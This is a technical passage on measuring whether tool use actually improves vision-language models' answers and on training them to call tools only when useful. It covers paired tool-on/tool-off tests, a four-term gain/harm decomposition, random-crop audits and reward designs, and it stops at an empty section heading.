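Developers often train a model to use tools and then compare it with the untrained version. *ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a set of tools that included an open-vocabulary detector, a text reader and an object counter. On V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs, the model's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 85.9%. That gain of 8.4 points combines the effect of the tools with whatever else the model learned from thousands of training questions. On a counting test, the average error fell from 44.7 objects to 11.6. The counter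 probably accounts for much of that improvement, since the trained model called it on every question, but confirming this would require running the trained model with its tools switched off.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, measured how much training improved models' answers when they had no tools. They trained two small Qwen models by reinforcement learning with crop-and-zoom, a tool that returns an enlarged part of the image, and trained copies in the same way without any tool. They then tested all of them without tools. Qwen2.5-VL rose from 48.4% before training to 63.6% after training with the tool and 64.4% after training without it. Qwen3-VL rose from 53.0% to 68.1% and 67.8%, respectively. Both models therefore improved by about 15 points, whether or not they had trained with the tool.

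A model can stop using its tools while its score rises. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes an agent that used tools in about 20% of its early training attempts and later abandoned them. Its final score was still 1.1 points higher than the 58.1% scored by an otherwise identical agent that had no tools during training or testing. The paper suggests that the early tool use helped the agent explore, though a gap that small could also be due to chance. An evaluator who looked only at the final score might have credited the improvement to tools the agent no longer used.

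### The four-term identity

The MED framework (Measure-Explain-Diagnose), which Ma and colleagues presented at the ICML 2026 conference, divides the difference between the two accuracies into four parts. Let S be the share of questions that the model answers correctly without tools, and F = 1 − S the share it gets wrong. With the tools available, accuracy is

A = F × P(right | F) + S × P(right | S)

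where P(right | F) is the chance that the model now answers correctly a question it got wrong without tools. Tool-free accuracy is simply S, so the net effect is G = A − S. Because S × P(right | S) − S equals −S × P(wrong | S),

G = F × P(right | F) − S × P(wrong | S)

The net effect is therefore the share of questions that the tools fixed minus the share they broke. The model either called a tool or did not on each of these questions, so each half splits in two:

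- Call gain = F × P(call | F) × P(right | call, F)
- Schema gain = F × P(no call | F) × P(right | no call, F)
- Call harm = S × P(call | S) × P(wrong | call, S)
- Schema harm = S × P(no call | S) × P(wrong | no call, S)

G = call gain + schema gain − call harm − schema harm

The two schema terms cover questions where no tool ran. Those answers may have changed because of the tool schema in the prompt or because of ordinary variation between runs.

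Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without tools. With the tools available, its answers change as follows:

| Without tools | With tools available | Questions | Answers that changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Calls a tool | 30 | 12 become right | call gain, +12 |
| Wrong | Makes no call | 10 | 1 becomes right | schema gain, +1 |
| Right | Calls a tool | 20 | 5 become wrong | call harm, −5 |
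| Right | Makes no call | 40 | 2 become wrong | schema harm, −2 |

The net gain is 12 + 1 − 5 − 2 = 6 points, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66%. A tool that fixed six answers and broke none would give the same net gain, but the builder would have much less to repair.

Each term is also a product of three factors, so the effect of improving each factor can be calculated separately. Here the call gain is 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12 points. If the model called a tool on all 40 questions it had got wrong, with the same success rate, the call gain would be 16 points. If it made the same number of calls but 60% succeeded instead of 40%, the gain would be 18 points. Improving the success rate would therefore help slightly more than making extra calls, which would also add cost and might break more answers.

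### How many questions the test needs

Only the questions whose answers changed are useful for judging whether the tools helped. In the example, 13 answers improved and 7 got worse. If the tools made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 26% of the time. The six-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the tools helped. With 400 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 52 to 28, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

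This calculation is the exact McNemar test. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) uses it to compare a model's answers to the same questions under two conditions, such as receiving a simulated detector report before or after its first answer. A test set needs about 430 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size in the example at the usual 5% significance level.

Random variation also inflates the four terms. At a temperature above zero, a model will sometimes answer the same question differently with no tool involved. These flips go both ways about equally often, so they leave the net effect roughly unchanged but make both the gains and the harms look larger than they are. Ma and colleagues set the temperature to zero to reduce the problem. An evaluator who can't do that should run the tool-free version twice and count the flips. If four answers improve and four get worse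 between the two runs, four of the 13 apparent fixes may be noise.

### What MED found

Ma and colleagues tested the models at 21 points during training on six sets of questions about fine detail in images. Qwen3-VL had already learned crop-and-zoom before its release, while Qwen2.5-VL had not. The training rewarded only correct final answers. The table gives average accuracy before and after training.

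| Model | Tool-free, before | Tool-free, after | Tool-available, before | Tool-available, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 48.4 | 63.4 | 41.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 53.0 | 69.3 | 61.2 | 74.2 |

Tool training raised Qwen2.5-VL's score by 23 points when the tool was available, but 15 of those points also appeared without the tool, so the tool-available scores alone overstate how much the tool helped. Most of the remaining gain came from the tool no longer lowering the model's score. The untrained model scored 6.4 points worse with the tool than without it, while the trained model scored only 2.0 points better with it. Qwen3-VL began with an 8.2-point advantage from the tool, which shrank to 4.9 points as the model got better at answering unaided.

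To summarise training in one number, Ma and colleagues added up the size of the change in tool-free accuracy at every checkpoint, did the same for the tool's net effect, and calculated the tool's share of the total. That share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL (95% interval roughly 0.20 to 0.41) and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL (roughly 0.10 to 0.31). The share counts declines as well as gains, and Qwen3-VL's 0.22 mostly reflects a tool that was becoming less useful relative to the model's own ability.

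Before training, when Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on a question it could answer without it, it got the answer wrong 39.8% of the time. After training, the figure was 4.4%. For Qwen3-VL, it fell from 15.7% to 6.8%. When the models called the tool on questions they could not answer without it, Qwen2.5-VL's success rate rose only from 9.7% to 13.2%, and Qwen3-VL's fell from 41.1% to 36.6%.

Those success rates are hard to compare, because the questions a model still gets wrong after training are harder than the ones it got wrong before. Ma and colleagues therefore also tracked a fixed set of questions, those each model had failed before training. Success on that set rose substantially, but hardly improved on the questions the models still could not answer without tools. The training had taught the models to do less damage with the tool, but had taught them little about using it on the hardest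 questions.

They also checked whether the crops explained the successes. Two doctoral students and Gemini 3 Pro examined all 269 questions whose answers a tool call had corrected at the end of training, and agreed that the crop was helpful in 93% of Qwen3-VL's cases but only 63% of Qwen2.5-VL's. In the other cases the answer may have changed for reasons unrelated to what the crop showed, such as the extra turn or chance.

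### The cost of showing a tool that the model cannot use

A tool-free test can understate a model's accuracy if it leaves the tool schema in the prompt and blocks the calls, even though this keeps the prompts matched. When Ma and colleagues tried this on the untrained models, accuracy was 5.8 points lower for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points lower for Qwen3-VL than with a prompt that did not mention the tool. On V*, Qwen3-VL fell from 82.7% to 57.1%.

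Using the blocked run as the baseline would greatly overstate the tool's benefit. Qwen3-VL scored 61.2% with the tool working, 21.2 points above its blocked score but only 8.2 above its tool-free score. The tool-free prompt should therefore omit the schema and the instructions about tools. The same effect matters in production, where a detector can go offline while its description stays in the prompt.

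### Sorting the failures that remain

For Qwen2.5-VL, Ma and colleagues looked at questions from three of the test sets that the model got wrong without tools both before and after training. The trained model still got 370 of them wrong with the tool available. It had made no call on 271 and had called the tool on 99. Two of the researchers sorted all 99 and a random 100 of the others:

| What happened | Cause | Number |
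|---|---|---|
| No call (100 sampled) | The model should have called the tool | 82 |
| No call (100 sampled) | A call would not clearly have helped | 18 |
| Call (all 99) | The crop showed the wrong place | 52 |
| Call (all 99) | The crop showed the answer, but the model answered wrongly | 37 |
| Call (all 99) | The crop was right, but the detail was still too small or unclear | 10 |

If the sample is typical, missed calls account for about 222 of the 370 failures (60%) and wrong crops for 14%. A better tool would not fix the missed calls. A builder whose agent uses a detector instead of the crop tool can count failures using the same categories from *OpenVLHarness*.

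### Questions that only the tools could solve

In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem by examining successful answers. They tested DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two small open models that write code to process images and do calculations, on photographs, text reading, charts and mathematics. In one run, an agent asked about the material of a glove wrote code that only reloaded the original picture. A model without tools answered the question correctly on its first try.

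They compared each agent with two tool-free alternatives: the same agent instructed not to write code, and the Pure-Text Reasoner, a separate model trained on similar data that contained no tool use. Of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one alternative. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. These figures favour the tool-free side somewhat, since two attempts will solve more questions than one.

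Comparing the same agent with and without tools is fairer. On questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, having tools available corrected 9.3% of the answers and turned 9.4% from right to wrong. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. Corrections and new errors also nearly cancelled out in the before-and-after test by Liu and colleagues, described in the previous section.

That result is more relevant to detectors because the tools included Grounding DINO and SAM 2. Comparing the answers immediately before and after a call takes little effort and shows exactly which calls did harm, but it misses delayed benefits. A detector call that only tells the model where to crop would count as useless, even if the model then found the answer in the crop.

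Guo and colleagues also altered finished runs to see which part of a call mattered. In one version they kept the agent's code but blanked out its result, and in another they kept the result but deleted the code. On ChartQA, a test of reading charts, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% with its tools and 83.3% without them, a gain of 4.8 points. With every result blanked it still scored 87.1%, which preserved 3.8 points of that gain. With the results kept and the code deleted, it scored only 80.2%. Writing the code seems to have helped the model reason, or suited the habits it had learned in training.

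### The causal audit: tools on and off

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) audits six small open models that use tools to crop and enlarge images as they reason. The audit combines paired runs with false tool results. Four of the models, DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3 and Thyme, are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that their developers trained to use such tools. The other two are Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

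The audit first compares each model with and without its tools on five benchmarks. The effect ranged from a loss of 3.7 points, for Qwen3-VL-8B on a set of real-world scenes, to a gain of 21.3, for Mini-o3 on VisualProbe, a hard visual search test. Qwen3-VL-8B also gained 11.7 points on VisualProbe, so tools could help a model on one benchmark and hurt it on another. DeepEyes gained nothing on any of the five.

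### Replacing every result

Wang and colleagues then ran the models with tools enabled but replaced each crop with one of the same shape from a random place in the same image. A model that used the content of its crops should do worse with random ones. The table gives accuracy on V*.

| Model | Real crops | No tools | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | not tested |
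| Thyme | 83.2 | 80.2 | 82.2 | not tested |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8 | 81.2 | 82.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 | 82.0 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 84.2 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 82.3 | 23.6 | 36.6 |

DeepEyes called its tool about once per question, but giving it random crops changed its score by the equivalent of one question. In one example, the model was asked what a glove was made of. It wrote that the glove was probably rubber and called the tool to confirm this. It received an image of random noise but still wrote that the texture matched rubber.

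Thyme's stable score is weaker evidence, because the model used its tool on only about one question in ten, so there was little to replace. Results from a single benchmark can also mislead. Pixel Reasoner lost only 2.1 points on V* but fell from 64.4% to 49.3% on the real-world scenes.

Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. It often recognised that the crop did not show what it had requested and tried again, so its average rose from 2.1 to 9.1 calls per question. It reached the 12-call limit in 85% of runs, and runs that ended without an answer counted as wrong. Wang and colleagues then repeated the test but forced the models to answer at the limit. Qwen3-VL-8B recovered from 30.4% to 73.0%, so most of its drop had come from running out of calls. Mini-o3 recovered only to 36.6%.

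A large drop in this test shows that a model depends on its tool, not that the tool improves its answers. Compared with using no tools, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 6.9 points higher with real crops and 11.2 points lower with random crops and a forced answer. A builder who saw only the fall from 91.1% to 30.4% would greatly overestimate the tool's value. The results also suggest that a tool that often fails may do more harm than good, because false evidence lowered the score more than real evidence raised it.

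The kind of false result also affects the score. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% when the tool returned a black image, twice its score when the tool returned a random crop. It could recognise the black image as a fault and answer from the original photograph. A plausible wrong result is a harder test, and it is also what a faulty detector usually produces.

### Replacing one result

Replacing every crop also changes what the model does next, so Wang and colleagues ran a narrower test that replaces one crop and holds everything before it fixed. They stopped the run at a tool call and recorded the probability the model gave each answer letter. They defined confidence as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. They measured it before the call, after the real crop, and after random crops, averaging over three of these. The value of the crop is the confidence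 after the real crop minus the average confidence after the random ones.

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.20 before the tool call, 0.70 after the real crop and 0.50 after a random one. The call seems to have added 0.50, but a random crop also added 0.30, so the content of the real crop accounts for only 0.20. Most of DeepEyes's gain also appeared with random crops. Its confidence rose by 0.41 on average after a real crop and by 0.36 after a random one. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rises were 0.20 and almost zero, so nearly all of its gain came from the content of the real crop.

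On V*, Qwen3-VL-8B still made 64% of its calls when its confidence measure was already above 0.95, which left almost no room for improvement. On the remaining calls, the real crop was worth 0.55 on average. The value of Mini-o3's crops fell during a run, from 0.10 for the first call to 0.01 for the fourth and later calls.

Wang and colleagues then sorted every run on V* for the four models they analysed in this way. They did not count a run as effective tool use if it had any of these faults:

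- The model made no call.
- Its confidence measure was above 0.95 before the first call.
- No crop was worth at least 0.01.
- The model kept calling after its confidence had passed 0.95, or reached the call limit.

By this standard, tool use was effective in 8% of DeepEyes's runs, 21% of Qwen3-VL-8B's, 24% of Qwen3-VL-4B's and 45% of Mini-o3's. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 6.9 points in total. Its effective runs added 7.6 points, so its other runs had a net loss of about 0.7.

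Part of that concentration follows from the definition, since a run counts as effective only if a crop raised the model's confidence in the correct answer. The split is also noisy. Mini-o3 gained 1.9 points in runs that Wang and colleagues classed as calling the tool without using its output, which they attribute to chance differences between the separate runs with and without tools. The low shares are still informative, and they stayed similar when Wang and colleagues varied the 0.95 and 0.01 thresholds.

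### Shifted and random boxes

Ma and colleagues studied only crop-and-zoom, as did Wang and colleagues, so their numbers do not apply to detectors. A crop returns part of an image the model has already seen, while a detector adds another model's judgement, which could help more or mislead more. Their methods do apply to detectors. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing a detector's box with a shifted or random one, and Liu and colleagues' false "not detected" message is already a test of this kind.

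For the helmet task, a builder can run the same orchestrator on the same photographs under six conditions:

1. No detector, with the tool schema removed from the prompt.
2. The real detector.
3. Shifted boxes. Each box keeps its size, label and score but moves to a random place where its IoU with every real object is below 0.1. If a crowded photograph has no such place, leave the photograph out of all six conditions.
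4. Random boxes, in which the number of boxes and their sizes also change.
5. An empty result, worded exactly as the program would word a real one.
6. Correct boxes from the labels, which show the most that a perfect detector could add.

If the program also draws the boxes on the image, it has to draw the false ones, or the model may detect a mismatch between the text and the picture. The program should force an answer at the call limit and report how often that happened.

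A test that only shifts the boxes can miss how a model uses a detector. In the invented photograph, the detector returns seven boxes for "person", including the jacket on the pole, and four for "helmet". A model that subtracts one count from the other would answer that three workers lack helmets, which is correct by luck. Moving the boxes doesn't change that answer, so the model would appear to ignore the detector. Changing the number of boxes or asking the model to point to each worker it counted would expose the subtraction.

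The combined results suggest different actions:

| Real detector compared with none | Shifted or random boxes compared with real ones | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Much worse | The model uses the boxes and gains from them. |
| Better | About the same | The gain comes from something else, such as the extra step or a longer prompt. |
| About the same | Much worse | The model relies on boxes that tell it nothing new, so detector errors are a pure risk. |
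| About the same | About the same | The model ignores the boxes. Change how the program presents them, or remove the detector. |

Giving the orchestrator correct boxes then shows how much a better detector could help. If accuracy is no higher than with the real detector, a more accurate detector will not improve the answers. The orchestrator may be unable to use even perfect boxes, as in Tripathy and Krishnan's experiment, where showing a small model the correct box hardly changed its next attempt.

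Replacing one detector result also works with a closed model that does not provide its probabilities. The program saves the conversation up to the detector's reply, then continues it ten times with the real reply and ten times with a reply whose boxes have been shifted, asking for an immediate answer each time. If the model is right nine times with the real boxes and four times with the shifted ones, the boxes mattered on that photograph. This takes 20 extra calls per photograph, so it is best done on a sample of photographs.

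These tests need a definition of a right answer. For a request to find every worker without a helmet, the simplest rule is to count a photograph as right only if the system reports all of those workers and nobody else. If each worker is scored separately, the results within a photograph are not independent. One bad photograph can produce six errors, which the McNemar test would treat as six separate pieces of evidence.

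### Removing tools one at a time

When a system has several tools, an evaluator can switch them off separately. *AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this with 209 difficult tasks based on real photographs and screenshots, such as matching a floor to a product and working out the cost of a renovation. The tools were web search, image search, page navigation and a code interpreter that can crop and measure images. None was a specialised detector. The table gives the share of tasks solved by two models from late 2025, with the number of tasks in brackets.

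| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.3% (57) | 17.7% (37) |
| Search only | 26.3% (55) | 13.4% (28) |
| Image processing only | 20.1% (42) | 17.2% (36) |
| None | 18.2% (38) | 13.4% (28) |

With the full set of tools, Gemini 3 Pro solved 19 more tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved nine more. Gemini got nearly all of its benefit from search and Claude from image processing, so a tool's value depends on the model using it. A builder who replaces the orchestrator should repeat the test.

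The benchmark's task selection favours tools. Su and colleagues removed tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve with its tools disabled, and kept only those on which Gemini 3 Flash used at least two kinds of tool. Tools would probably help less on an ordinary mix of questions. Even with this selection, Gemini 3 Pro solved 18.2% of the tasks without tools. Differences of a few tasks can also arise by chance. Gemini 3 Flash solved 21.1% of the tasks in one run, but picking one of 16 runs at random for each task gave 18.1%, which is six tasks fewer.

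The order in which an evaluator adds tools changes the apparent value of each one. Image processing let Gemini solve four more tasks when it was the only tool, but only two more when search was already available. The gains reported in *OpenVLHarness* also depend on order, because it adds the parts of its system one at a time. Giving the model full tool descriptions and turning raw tool output into short, readable observations raised its two overall scores by 3.4 and 3.2 points compared with giving it the raw tools. Letting the model look again at images its tools had produced added another 3.1 and 4.5 points, bringing the totals to 47.1 and 52.5. A system's score can therefore depend on how a program presents a detector's results as well as on the detector itself.

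For a system with a detector and a crop-and-zoom tool, four runs are enough to separate their effects: neither tool, each tool alone, and both. Suppose accuracy is 70% with neither, 76% with the detector, 75% with crop-and-zoom and 77% with both. The detector adds six points alone but only two when the model can already zoom in, and the two-point gain is the one to weigh against the cost of hosting the detector.

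## Training the model to call a tool only when it helps

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. Most work on visual tools uses a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which treats the attempts at one question as a group. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the result, called the advantage, is positive, training makes every token the model wrote in that attempt more probable, and if it is negative, less probable.

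Suppose a model makes eight attempts at counting the bareheaded workers in the invented photograph, and five give the right number. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.48. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. Two of the right attempts called no tool. Two more called the detector after the model had already written the right number, and one found the man on the roof only because the detector drew a box around him. Training strengthens the two unnecessary calls as much as the useful one, because the score depends only on whether the answer is right.

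Scoring only the answer may cause the wasted calls that Ma and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured, but poor training examples, or training questions that need no tool, could also produce them.

### Answer-only training with a detector

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools*, trained two Qwen2.5-VL models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to use four tools: an open-vocabulary detector, a depth estimator, an edge detector and crop-and-zoom. Their system, ReVPT, scores an attempt 1 if the answer is right and in the required format, and −1 otherwise.

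With reinforcement learning alone, the model called tools less and less. The researchers therefore added a supervised stage before it, often called a cold start. They collected questions that Qwen2.5-VL 7B had answered wrongly, had GPT-4.1 solve some of them with the tools, and trained the models on about 1,500 of its correct solutions. They then used reinforcement learning on 20,000 other questions. Adding a sentence or two to each example about whether a tool suited the question raised the 7B model's accuracy after the cold start from 77.8% to 80.2% on CV-Bench, which tests counting, position, depth and distance.

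After both stages, the 3B model's accuracy on CV-Bench had risen from 72.6% to 81.2%. The same model trained by reinforcement learning without tools reached only 72.9%, so the tools seem to account for nearly all of the gain. They added little to the 7B model, whose accuracy rose from 74.4% to 84.2% when trained with tools and to 83.3% when trained without them. The tool-free 7B model also did better than ReVPT on two other perception tests.

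To measure the detector's contribution, Zhou and colleagues removed it from the 3B model's examples and instructions and repeated the training:

| Test | All tools | Without the detector | Without the depth estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 81.6 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| MMVP, fine visual differences | 70.3 | 63.3 | 63.7 |
| BLINK, counting | 60.8 | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| BLINK, spatial relations | 81.1 | 84.6 | 76.2 |

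As expected, the detector helped with counting, but the model judged spatial relations better without it. On MMVP, removing the depth estimator lowered the score almost as much as removing the detector.

Zhou and colleagues also list failures. In one, the detector labelled a mattress as a pillow, and the model wrongly answered a question it could solve unaided. In another, the model received a correct depth map and ignored it. It also chose tools that did not help, or that interfered with its own reading of the picture. These are again errors of over-trust and under-trust, and scoring only the final answer during training does not show which one occurred.

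### Rewarding tools only where the model needs them

Mao and colleagues (August 2026) changed both training stages in ToolVision, which starts from Qwen3-VL 8B. They argue that examples from a strong model teach a small one the wrong habits. A strong model can write accurate crop coordinates itself, but a small model that copies it crops the wrong place. When they trained the small model on correct solutions by the much stronger Qwen3.6-plus, its accuracy on V* fell from 77.5% to 59.7%. On V* and two similar tests, the model trained this way cropped images for 54% to 74% of questions and never used the detector to place a crop.

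They built ToolVision's examples differently:

1. For each question the small model fails, a strong model proposes up to two tool operations, and a program runs them.
2. Eight models, some of them small, answer the question from the evidence gathered so far. If two of the eight are right before a detector crop and five after it, the crop's gain is 3/8.
3. The program drops a line of attack when the gain is negative, or when two steps in a row add nothing. It keeps at most the best two and stops after six steps.
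4. Only solutions that end in a right answer become examples.

Training on 4,057 examples, some of them direct answers, left accuracy on V* about the same, at 77.0%. But the model now used the detector to place crops on 29% to 35% of the questions in the three tests.

Before reinforcement learning, Mao and colleagues measured which questions needed a tool. The model answered each question 16 times without tools. If it was right at most eight times, it made eight more attempts with tools available but optional. A question received a weight w of 0.5 if at least two of these attempts used a tool and succeeded while at most one succeeded directly, and 0.2 if exactly one succeeded with a tool. Questions that the model had answered correctly 9 to 15 times without tools received zero. The reward was

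R = correct answer + 0.2 × valid format + w × tool success − 0.05 × (calls beyond six)

where tool success is 1 only if the answer is right, the model called a tool and every call ran without an error.

Let p be the chance of a right answer after calling a tool and q the chance when answering directly. If the format is valid and every call runs, calling a tool earns more reward on average when p(1 + w) > q. With w = 0, the call has to make a right answer more likely. With w = 0.2 on every question, a model that answers 90% of easy questions correctly without a tool would earn more by calling one even if that lowered its accuracy to 76%, because 0.76 × 1.2 ≈ 0.91.

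Mao and colleagues tested both a uniform bonus of this kind and their own reward on the model that had copied Qwen3.6-plus. The table gives accuracy except in the last column, which gives the average counting error on FSC-147, a set of photographs with many similar objects.

| Version | V* | HR-Bench 4K, very large images | MME-RealWorld-CN, real scenes | FSC-147 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.5 | 72.4 | 57.4 | 44.7 |
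| Copied examples, weighted bonus | 83.8 | 78.9 | 68.2 | 13.5 |
| Matched examples, uniform bonus | 77.0 | 76.0 | 50.6 | 12.2 |
| Matched examples, weighted bonus (ToolVision) | 85.9 | 81.4 | 68.7 | 11.6 |

The uniform bonus also produced more pointless operations, such as displaying the unmodified image again. Without a bonus, tool calls fell to zero while the total reward kept rising.

ToolVision learned to choose tools sensibly. It called the counting tool on all FSC-147 questions, the text reader on 84% of questions in a text-reading test, and the detector on 72% of V* questions. It almost never cropped images using its own coordinates.

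Those habits matter more for some tasks than others. The version with copied examples placed crops with the detector on at most 0.5% of questions, yet scored only 2.1 points lower on V*, so the detector probably explains a small part of the gain there. The evidence that the tool helps is much stronger for counting. The counting tool alone has an average error of 14.8, compared with 44.7 for the untrained model and 11.6 for ToolVision, so it achieves about 90% of ToolVision's improvement. The remaining improvement shows that the trained model did more than pass on the tool's count.

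### Tools as scaffolding

A model can stop using a tool and still benefit from having practised with it, although Mao and colleagues treat the disappearance of tool calls as a failure. *Diversity Over Frequency* (June 2026) calls this benefit scaffolding. Its experiments train Mini-o3, a 7B model that already used crop-and-zoom, on 1,200 questions about how objects are arranged in three dimensions. Some versions add an entropy term to the training objective to encourage the model to vary its attempts.

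| Training | Attempts using a tool, start and end | Accuracy on 3DSRBench |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only reward | 20%, 2% | 59.2 |
| Tools banned | 0%, 0% | 58.1 |
| Bonus for right answers that used a tool | 20%, 100% | 59.9 |
| Answer-only reward with entropy term | 20%, 3% | 62.9 |
| Tools banned, with entropy term | 0%, 0% | 57.8 |

The entropy results are better evidence of scaffolding than the 1.1-point gap between the first two rows, because the entropy term added 3.7 points when the model could use tools during training and nothing when it could not. The score of 62.9 is somewhat inflated because it is the highest the model reached on the benchmark at any point in training.

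The tool bonus led to about three times as many crops per question, but the crops covered much the same places. Crops from different attempts at a question had an average IoU of 0.56 with the bonus, 0.55 without it and 0.49 with the entropy term.

In a smaller experiment on X-rays and other medical images, the model could use a detector and a segmentation model. It scored 46.3% with answer-only training, 47.2% with the tool bonus and 48.8% with the entropy term. The experiment did not include an agent that never had tools, so it cannot confirm that practice with a detector has a lasting benefit.

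Scaffolding is also less likely when the tool supplies information the model can't work out itself. A model may learn from earlier crops to judge which of two large objects is nearer, but it can hardly learn to see a head that fills 16 pixels of a photograph that the program shrank before the model received it.

### Giving credit to a single call

Scoring each tool call is a more direct remedy for answer-only scoring. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a 7B model that writes code to crop images and make calculations. The training program prompts the model for an answer just before a tool call and again after the model has considered the result. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the value of the call is the second score minus the first.

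| Answer before the call | Answer after | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Credits the call and the reasoning on both sides of it |
| Right | Right | Credits only the reasoning before the call |
| Right | Wrong | Blames the call and the reasoning after it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Spares the call, since the question may have needed one |

Rewarding the difference between the two scores prevents the model from increasing its reward by writing its answer early, which can raise both scores. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum instead, average accuracy on five tests was 67.5%, compared with 72.0% for the difference. On V*, the full method reached 89.6% accuracy and took 2.3 seconds per question, while the most accurate rival agent reached 88.7% and took 3.6 seconds.

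A before-and-after comparison still gives a call full credit when a random crop would have prompted the same correction, as often happened with DeepEyes in the previous section. Peng, Liu and colleagues (*When Should a VLM Look?*, 2026) therefore measured the model's confidence in the right answer after the real crop, after random patches of the same size, and when it answered immediately. They call a crop spurious unless confidence after it is higher than in both other cases by a small margin.

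Their study is also the best test so far of the hypothesis about answer-only rewards. They trained copies of one Qwen2.5-VL 7B model on the same questions, changing only the reward. The table's last column is the number of calls multiplied by the share that were not spurious.

| Reward | Accuracy on V* | Calls per question | Spurious calls | Useful calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, after the cold start | 71.7 | 2.68 | 88.2% | 0.3 |
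| Answer only | 80.1 | 1.84 | 82.1% | 0.3 |
| Before-and-after credit, similar to TACO | 85.1 | 2.45 | 62.9% | 0.9 |
| Credit only for calls that beat both alternatives | 89.5 | 1.78 | 31.4% | 1.2 |

Answer-only training removed many spurious calls but added no useful ones. The spurious calls were already present after the cold start, so answer-only rewards did not cause them here. The experiment therefore doesn't support the full hypothesis, only the narrower claim that these rewards don't teach a model which calls are worth making.

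Peng and colleagues' reward and their measure of spurious calls use the same comparisons, which could favour their method. In a separate check, they stopped each model at its first call and compared its accuracy when it answered immediately with its accuracy after receiving the real crop. The crop changed accuracy by +6.8 points for their own model, 0.0 for the cold-start model and −1.1 for the answer-only model. They trained only with crops, for which a random patch is an obvious substitute. Training with a detector would need a different false result for comparison, and the shifted boxes described in the previous section are a good candidate.

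Answer-only rewards can also discourage good calls. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines this in text models that use tools for mathematics, coding and decision tasks. Suppose three of four attempts succeed, each with two turns and 50 tool-call tokens. The failed attempt has four turns, because the model retries after errors, and 240 tool-call tokens. Some versions of GRPO average the scores over turns, which gives 6/10 here. Each tool-call token then has an advantage of about 0.82 in the successful attempts and −1.22 in the failed one. These advantages add up to 150 × 0.82 − 240 × 1.22, or about −170, so training discourages tool calls overall even though most attempts succeeded. With this averaging, the total is negative whenever wrong attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than right ones.

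In that study's main example, the model kept calling tools at about the same rate, but a smaller share of its calls ran successfully, and its accuracy fell below that of a model without tools. The result of answer-only training therefore depends on the starting model and on what its failed attempts look like, and useless calls are only one possible result.

### Removing redundant calls

Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026), in *R²*, first asked how many questions can benefit from a tool at all. They ran Qwen3-VL 8B on each question five times with crop-and-zoom and five times without it, and sorted the questions in seven benchmarks:

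| Type of question | Right with tools | Right without | Share of each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no tool | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 20–68% |
| Benefits from the tool | 4 or 5 | 0 to 2 | 0–12% |
| Too hard either way | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 12–55% |
| Harmed by the tool | 0 to 2 | 4 or 5 | 0–3% |
| Unclear | all other results | | 13–22% |

A question counts as helped or harmed only if the model called the tool in at least three of the five runs. The shares of helped and harmed questions also depend on the model. With Mini-o3 making the calls, the tool helped on up to 15% of a benchmark's questions and harmed up to 15%.

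Zhao and colleagues then added a small penalty for redundant calls. It only affects how correct answers rank against one another, so a wrong answer never gains from avoiding redundant calls. To estimate redundancy, they replaced a crop with random ones and checked whether the reasoning that followed became less probable. They also applied a fixed penalty to every call on questions that need no tool.

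A model trained with Zhao and colleagues' method made 12% fewer tool calls than one given answer-only training, with nearly the same average accuracy (68.1% against 68.0%). On questions where tools do harm, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 61.5%. A simpler version that treated every call as redundant roughly halved the number of calls, but accuracy on questions where tools help fell from 75.9% to 70.7%.

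The method mostly removed repeated calls. The trained model still averaged 0.97 calls on questions that need no tool and 1.00 on questions that benefit from one, so it had not learned when to skip the call. A builder can often move that decision out of the model and into ordinary code.

### What a builder can do without training

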